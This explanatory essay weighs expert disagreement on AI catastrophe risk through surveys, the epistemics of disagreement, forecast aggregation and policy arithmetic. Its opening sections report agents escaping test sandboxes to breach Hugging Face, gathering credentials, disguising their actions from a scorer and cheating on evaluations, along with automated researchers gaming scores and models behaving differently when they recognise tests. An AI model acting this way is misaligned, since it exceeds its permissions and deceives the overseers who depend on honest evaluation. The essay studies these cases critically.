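Much of the evidence supports the view that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of security and test design. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, focuses on gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. OpenAI's current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before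 the breach.

The scoring was poor too. Suppose a scorer gives 1 for a flag and 0 for everything else. Honest work on an impossible task scores 0, so a cheat with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected score. If correctly reporting that the task was impossible scored 0.3, the cheat would have to work more than 30% of the time to do better. Engineers can make that change, but they have to know which tasks are impossible. Otherwise, they will teach models to give up on hard ones.

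People who see early evidence of unintended goals can accept all of this. Poor isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them continued after writing that they should not. Other companies have had the same problem. METR (2025) had already found models cheating on its tests while aware that users would not want it, and The Decoder reports that METR has since documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

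The incident fits instrumental convergence only in part. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access for the group, which looks like the pursuit of resources. They gave much less priority to staying in operation. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Explaining this as preservation of the group would leave the theory predicting very little, because it would then fit both self-preservation and self-sacrifice.

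OpenAI's explanation lies between the two readings. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and training rewarded them. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams. If so, habits that the company had rewarded in one setting spread to others where they were unwanted, much as in Betley's experiment, and weak security allowed them to cause damage. This explanation doesn't require a hidden plan. But stronger security would not remove the habits, and a more capable model might get past defences that would have stopped this one. METR had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence for this account comes mainly from OpenAI.

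### Alignment research done by AI

Developers can also change the habits themselves, and AI can help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that beat human researchers at one open problem, which was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Later, in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks.

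For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt. A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

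Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's output, so the agents could not copy better answers from Claude. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. That comparison is unfair to the researchers, who each had up to eight hours and no chance to test and revise, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts.

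Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The team measured this with the same auditing tool that Sonnet had been optimising against, so the true gain may be smaller.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they can measure it, but much weaker evidence about more capable systems. Most of the models had only two to seven billion parameters. In June, nobody had a benchmark for hundreds of agents building a secret message board, so automated researchers would have had no score to improve. The team did not test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's trouble grew. Some failures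 may also appear only after days of work, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes.

The automated researchers worked in conditions similar to those in July, with a shared forum and an automatic scorer. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The human researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more focused on raising its score might tamper with the evaluation.

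### What a clean test is worth

All such results are harder to trust when models can recognise tests, as the blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would have a 37% chance of completing 500 test runs without misbehaving, compared with about 1 in 24,000 if it never recognised a test. A developer who took this result at face value would conclude that the true rate of misbehaviour was probably below 0.6%.

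Models do not always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Recognising the evaluation made the agents in July behave worse, because they were trying to satisfy a scorer. They worked hard to disguise their actions, which they expected the scorer to read, but wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. A model's behaviour in a test may depend on what it thinks the tester is checking, so a developer learns most from checks that the model does not expect.

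One informative experiment would repeat the July conditions on a sealed network, with impossible tasks, other agents within reach and the new safeguards switched off. If models trained to stop and report did so, even on kinds of task their training had not covered, that would favour the view that ordinary engineering can fix the problem. If they found new ways round the rules, and more capable models did so more often after the same training, that would favour the other view. Outside investigators could also retrain a model without the rewards for probing and see whether the behaviour disappears in other settings. To learn how agents behave outside tests, they would need companies to record how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary work, in a form that outsiders could check.

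## What keeps the experts apart

Experiments like these would bring people closer only if both sides agreed in advance on what each result would mean. In several studies, researchers have examined whether the two sides could agree on such tests and what else keeps them apart. They also found that the size of the gap depends heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

### How far apart the experts are

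AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results of the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016. The project emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The answers therefore predate the attack on Hugging Face and nearly all the recent evidence about automated research.

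The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2016 forecast put the date at 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full definition, which excludes advantages that come from being human, such as being allowed on a jury. The definition covers what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it.

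AI Impacts also asked for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%. About half the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began in 2025 with more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. A third survey, from February 2026, covers 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an event for people who lead work on catastrophic risk.

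| Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, assuming it happens before 2100 |

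The safety leaders' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The high median is unsurprising, since people rarely devote their careers to a danger they think negligible. The effect was even stronger in an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event began was between 40 and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% to a very similar question, though the Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" and came more than two years later.

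Who replies could also bias the results. One reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round, objected that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey at all. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but similar rates don't rule out that the worried members of each group were likelier to reply. Other biases may make the forecast dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio adds that staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts got its addresses.

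None of these biases can fully explain the disagreement, because experts on the same panel also differ widely. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

### How wording changes the answer

The first two rows of the table come from the same survey, yet their dates are 56 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an even larger gap in the 2023 round, with 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks are not part of any job.

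AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Respondents may picture surgeons and nursery teachers when asked about "every occupation", but something more like a list of technical problems when asked about "every task". Someone could quote either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey as what AI researchers believe.

Questions about danger have a similar problem. In AI Impacts' survey, half the researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. A person can hold both views, giving such an outcome a 10% chance while worrying more about something else.

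The same figure can also describe very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. They counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. A very costly cyberattack could pass that threshold without killing anyone. The 10% in AI Impacts' survey is for much worse outcomes, but with no deadline.

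Experts disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that it does, while more than half said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

Survey organizers sometimes misread the answers they collect. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress to its panel and asked what share of panelists would choose each description in December 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers on a forum pointed out the mistake.

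Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both could reasonably answer 23%, though the first considers rapid progress impossible.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get experts to resolve their differences, and it published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

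The groups read, debated online and talked on video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

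At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the other group's. Even the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding cannot explain much of the remaining gap.

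The participants also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own in demanding ways, including by avoiding being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

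Simple arithmetic shows why even a good crux may do so little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives AI an 80% chance of passing some test by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it passed and lower it to 13% if it failed. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives AI a 20% chance of passing. He would move to 0.4% if it passed and 0.025% if it failed. If AI fails, the gap between them nearly halves, from 24.9 percentage points to about 13. If AI passes, the sceptic's estimate quadruples, but the gap grows to 27.6 points. If both had given AI the same chance of passing, neither could expect the result to narrow the gap on average, because each person's possible changes of mind, weighted by how likely they are, have to average out to zero.

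The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The institute asked how likely extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being was within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics expected great danger eventually, but not in this century. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

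This is good evidence that long-run expectations matter more than forecasts for 2030. But the institute extended the period and broadened the range of harms at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the agreement. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. No test that finishes by 2030 would settle all three questions.

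The participants were few and the institute had chosen them for their strong views, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts are in general. They also argued before AI agents had attacked a company or sped up research at Anthropic. Nobody has published a repeat of the exercise with the same people.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the gap?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) suggests that people sceptical of existential risk from AI often haven't encountered the arguments for it. (P(doom) is shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

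The respondents' answers formed two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool and the other as an agent. Those in the tool cluster tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. "Scalable oversight" refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with instrumental convergence, but the link was weak. The correlation between familiarity and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5%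 of the variation in that belief.

In the survey, 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. The detailed results show that 63% had either never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it. A reader of the abstract alone would think the experts much more ignorant than they were.

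Field's sample also included very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of the respondents, which is about ten people, or eight if some respondents did not state their job, as the published percentages suggest. Most had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. A handful of people who are both very concerned and very familiar with the terms could produce much of the correlation.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments. A job in AI safety would both teach people the arguments and make them worry. The test also measured vocabulary from only one side of the dispute. Most respondents barely knew the technical name for the idea that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, yet 51% expected this to happen.

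There is better evidence on whether learning the arguments changes minds, and it goes against Field's explanation. Field asked respondents to read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and found no clear change in their views. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their views either. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some researchers give the subject little thought, but not why the best-informed sceptics remain sceptical.

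### Different starting points

In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Such choices strongly affect a forecast because they determine what looks normal before anyone examines the details.

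None of the comparisons fits AI well. Electricity did not help design better versions of itself, and no earlier species built, trained and tested the species that displaced it. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, its probability is 33% when each step is 80% likely and 3% when each is 50% likely, so two people who differ moderately about each step can differ tenfold about the conclusion.

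Profession seems to matter less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the study could easily have missed a difference between people at those companies and everyone else.

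Experts' views on AI may differ depending on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at frontier companies.

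Company staff may know things that academics don't, because they use unreleased models and see results that their employers keep private, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Careful people with different evidence should often reach different conclusions, so this could explain much of the dispute about 2027. It explains much less of the gap in the 2023 collaboration, where both sides worked through the same background materials.

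Staff at frontier companies also have money at stake, though it isn't obvious which way this would bias them, since talk of AI's enormous power may attract investors but talk of its enormous danger may attract regulators. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former staff, reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduces it. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He no longer works at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so his estimate does not depend on a salary from either.

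Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has a company, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a book. Safety nonprofits raise money from donors who think the danger is serious. Public figures on all sides would lose some reputation if they changed their minds. These interests are a reason to check each person's claims, but they can't show which claims are false.

### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's standard example, from 2007, two friends split a restaurant bill equally and each work out the share. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has any reason, apart from the disputed calculation, to think the other made the mistake.

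Adam Elga made this more precise in the same year. He argued that before thinking about the question, a person should estimate how likely she is to be right if she and the other person disagree. Once they do disagree, she should be only that confident that she is right. With a true peer, that likelihood is 50%. Views like Christensen's and Elga's are called conciliatory.

Thomas Kelly objects that they ignore how well each person reasoned. If the first friend added up the bill correctly, the bill supports her answer, and someone else's slip doesn't remove that support. In 2005 Kelly defended a steadfast view, which lets her keep her belief. By 2010 he had moved to a middle position, where both the original evidence and the disagreement count.

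Elga recognised that a serious dispute, unlike one over a restaurant bill, usually extends to many connected questions. Two people who disagree about abortion therefore each have reasons to think the other a poor judge, and need not treat each other as peers. Field's two clusters of researchers disagree in the same way. A researcher who thinks that AI is a tool, that off switches work and that the risks are overstated will have a low opinion of a colleague who rejects all three claims. But that opinion relies on the disputed beliefs, and Christensen thinks he must not judge a colleague by them. On Christensen's view, both camps should probably be less confident than they are.

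Kelly's advice is of little use to most outsiders, because they have not worked out the answer themselves and have to decide whose answer to trust.

### Choosing between experts

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts. They are the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, the opinions of people able to judge expertise, the experts' interests, and their track records.

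A novice who cannot follow every argument may still notice who answers objections. By this test, the most extreme claims do badly. LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate does not account for the possibility of repairing them, and some of the short-timeline forecasts rely on a few months of data from one company. The more careful writers do better. Chan and colleagues list the obstacles that could prevent an intelligence explosion, and Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in September that they had underestimated the risks of testing. But Goldman warned that a quick and confident reply may only show skill at debating.

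Credentials hardly help, because LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and they disagree with him about the danger.

Counting how many experts hold a view helps only if they reached it somewhat independently. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, so their agreement adds no support for his opinion. AI experts are more independent than that, but they read the same papers and listen to the same people. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

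If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters is 0.3, the 59 safety leaders provide about as much information as 3.2 independent forecasters, and the 1,489 researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions about extinction provide about as much as 3.3. No one knows the true correlation, but if it is near 0.3, surveying more of the same kind of people adds almost no information.

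### Who has been right so far

Track records are the most useful of Goldman's tests, because a novice can check whether a prediction came true even if she couldn't have made it herself.

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters to forecast four measures of AI progress. On average, the specialists gave the results that later occurred a 25% chance, and the superforecasters gave them 10%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. In the institute's 2025 panel, only 23% of experts expected AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. By September 2026 Astra had nearly mastered the benchmark's hardest tier.

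This should lower an outsider's confidence in the sceptics of the 2023 collaboration, who were mainly superforecasters, but not by much. An AI's good score in mathematics is only weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

The dates in AI Impacts' surveys give weaker evidence of the same error. The combined forecast for machines that can do every task moved earlier in each new round, by two years, then 12, then five. Forecasters who use their evidence well should find it hard to predict which way their forecasts will move next. Three moves in the same direction, by partly different groups, suggest but don't prove that researchers have been reacting too slowly to the evidence.

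People who expected faster progress have also been wrong. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. *AI 2027* has a better record. In February 2026 its writers graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that the quantities it had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something the scenario placed 30 months after publication would take about 46. The grades were self-assigned and covered less than a year, but few of the scenario's critics had made predictions specific enough to grade.

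People who expected rapid gains in what AI can do have generally been more accurate than those who didn't, though some of their predicted dates were too early. People who expected firms and hospitals to adopt AI gradually have been more accurate than those who expected fast adoption. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and a forecaster who was right about mathematics benchmarks may have no special insight into it.

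### Combining the estimates

Suppose an outsider has checked all this and still trusts two experts equally. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 10%. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 5%.

She could also convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and take the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, and

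√(1/999 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0105

This is a probability of about 1%. The two methods use the same opinions and differ by a factor of five.

The ordinary average is the right one if she thinks that one expert has the correct account and she has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks that both experts are partly right and that each has probably missed the truth by some multiple. It also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not:

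| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical expert | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Concerned expert | 10% | 53% |
| Ordinary average, if the experts update and she then averages | 5% | 27% |
| Ordinary average, if she updates the average itself | 5% | 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds, in either order | 1% | 9.5% |

The geometric mean has its own weakness, since one overconfident sceptic can lower it a lot. If the lower estimate were 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.03%, while the ordinary average would still be about 5%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other expert thought. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

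The final median forecasts in the 2023 collaboration were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure measures the danger, and an outsider who reports only one of them hides the disagreement. Some of the sceptics would not have cared much which one was reported. Many sceptics considered even their own forecasts worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

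## What is owed while the experts disagree

People who disagree about the danger can still agree about what to do. The sceptic who wanted the same policies at a 1% risk as at 25% is an example. They also have to agree about when to act, because a government can do harm by moving too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, but they make no policy recommendations. Several people who helped write their report, including Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, have argued elsewhere for different ways to resolve the dilemma.

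If a government had passed a law in 2023 that identified risky models by the computing power used in their first stage of training, the law would have missed much of the later improvement, which came from post-training and from running models for longer. Companies would still have had to comply. Waiting is also risky, because AI changes faster than people can study it. In the year before Bengio and colleagues' report, the length of coding tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. A careful two-year study would describe models that few people still used. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

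### Which doubts research can settle in time

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive while people can still use it. Some of it will arrive in time. A company can test fairly quickly whether its safeguards stop a beginner from getting help with a pathogen, and another year of data from Anthropic and OpenAI should help show whether their research is still accelerating.

Other doubts will remain after the time for a useful decision has passed. Nobody can observe a system far more capable than today's before somebody builds it, and results from weaker systems may not apply to it. There is also little evidence about rare disasters before they happen. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for ten years is still about 90%, so ten years without a disaster is only weak evidence that the danger isn't real. And no experiment can show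 how to weigh the harm of delaying a cure against the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

### When the disagreement matters

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a safety measure would cut that loss by a tenth. If the chance of the disaster is p, the measure saves 100p units on average. If it costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when p is above 1%. An expert who puts p at 0.1% would reject the measure, and one who puts p at 10% would accept it. If the measure cost 0.05 units, the threshold would fall to 0.05% and both experts would accept it.

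| Cost of the measure | Worth taking above | Expected net gain if the chance is 0.1% | Expected net gain if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | +0.05 | +9.95 |
| 1 | 1% | −0.9 | +9 |
| 20 | 20% | −19.9 | −10 |

These two experts disagree only about measures that cost between 0.1 and 10 units. Outside that range, a government doesn't need to know which of them is right. But the range depends on how well the measure works. If a measure costing 0.05 units cut the loss by a thousandth instead of a tenth, the threshold would be 5%, and the experts would disagree about it.

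The same numbers can be used to decide when to wait. Suppose an official thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right, and a year-long study would show which one is. Taking the 1-unit measure now has an expected gain of 4.05 units. Waiting for the study, and acting only if it supports the higher estimate, has an expected gain of 4.5 units if none of the danger falls within that year. If more than 9% of the danger does, acting now is better. The official also gains nothing by waiting for a study that wouldn't settle the question.

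### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the example, whoever pays for the measure also suffers the whole loss, but a company that a disaster would bankrupt might bear only 50 of the 1,000 units. For that company, the 1-unit measure is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 20%, so it would refuse even if its own experts put the chance at 10%. This is one reason to make companies pay for harm, and also a reason not to rely on that alone. In a passage that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that governments need to regulate them as well.

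Restrictions can also deprive people of the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths, or 0.075% of everyone now alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. An expert who puts the total chance at 0.1% would need the delay to remove three quarters of the danger, while one who puts it at 10% would need it to remove less than a hundredth. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. If clinical trials take as long as Narayanan expects, slowing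 AI by a year might delay the cures by less than a year.

An expected-value calculation also treats a permanent loss as just a large one. A country can repeal a bad law, but nobody can reverse an extinction or recall a model whose parameters are on the internet.

The example also takes the chance of disaster as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, some of the gap between the experts' estimates may come from different assumptions about how careful people will be.

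### Precaution, and its risks

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for dealing with uncertain but irreversible harm. Governments adopted a mild version in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. This rules out waiting for proof, but it doesn't settle which measures are cost-effective, and that is most of what the AI experts disagree about.

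A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something new to show first that it is safe. For frontier AI, this would in effect ban much more capable systems, since nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a rule this strict forbids every option, including restriction, because restrictions carry risks too. Germany, for example, sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fossil fuels had replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

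In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle. He argued that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is reasonable under three conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Estimates of AI risk that run from 0.12% to 20% are hardly reliable, and extinction is unacceptable. But anyone waiting for a cure cares a great deal about the gains. Gardiner's argument therefore gives strong support to keeping AI systems away from nuclear weapons, which sacrifices almost nothing, and weaker support to a general halt. People who want a halt can reply that humanity would still get the cures later, but some patients would die before then.

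### Slowing down or stopping

The case for a slowdown became much stronger once researchers had a good use for the extra time. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because trying to solve alignment with that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet.

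*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter signed by AI company employees, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asks for an international effort to prepare tools for a slowdown, in case the world needs one later. Gold (2026) overstated this request in a CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which said the employees had urged the US government to slow development. In a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, says that the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is today.

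Amodei went further on 30 November and outlined a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and let the government block models that independent testers find unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and the companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

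If each generation of models takes six months, that wait would slow research by a third at most. Even if all research stopped for the 90 days, the cycle would lengthen only to nine months. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, so the company would still move about 1.3 times as fast as it used to. In practice, its researchers would keep working with the older model and lose less time. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told reporters that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

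The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants AI development to stop. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but people might not survive the first failure of a system that can overpower them. In 2025 the institute's researchers drafted a treaty that would ban even training runs far smaller than those behind today's leading models and put large clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. If MIRI is right about the danger, milder measures may only postpone the disaster, but experts dispute whether the danger is that great. Enforcement would also get harder every year, as better chips and methods let a smaller cluster do the same work.

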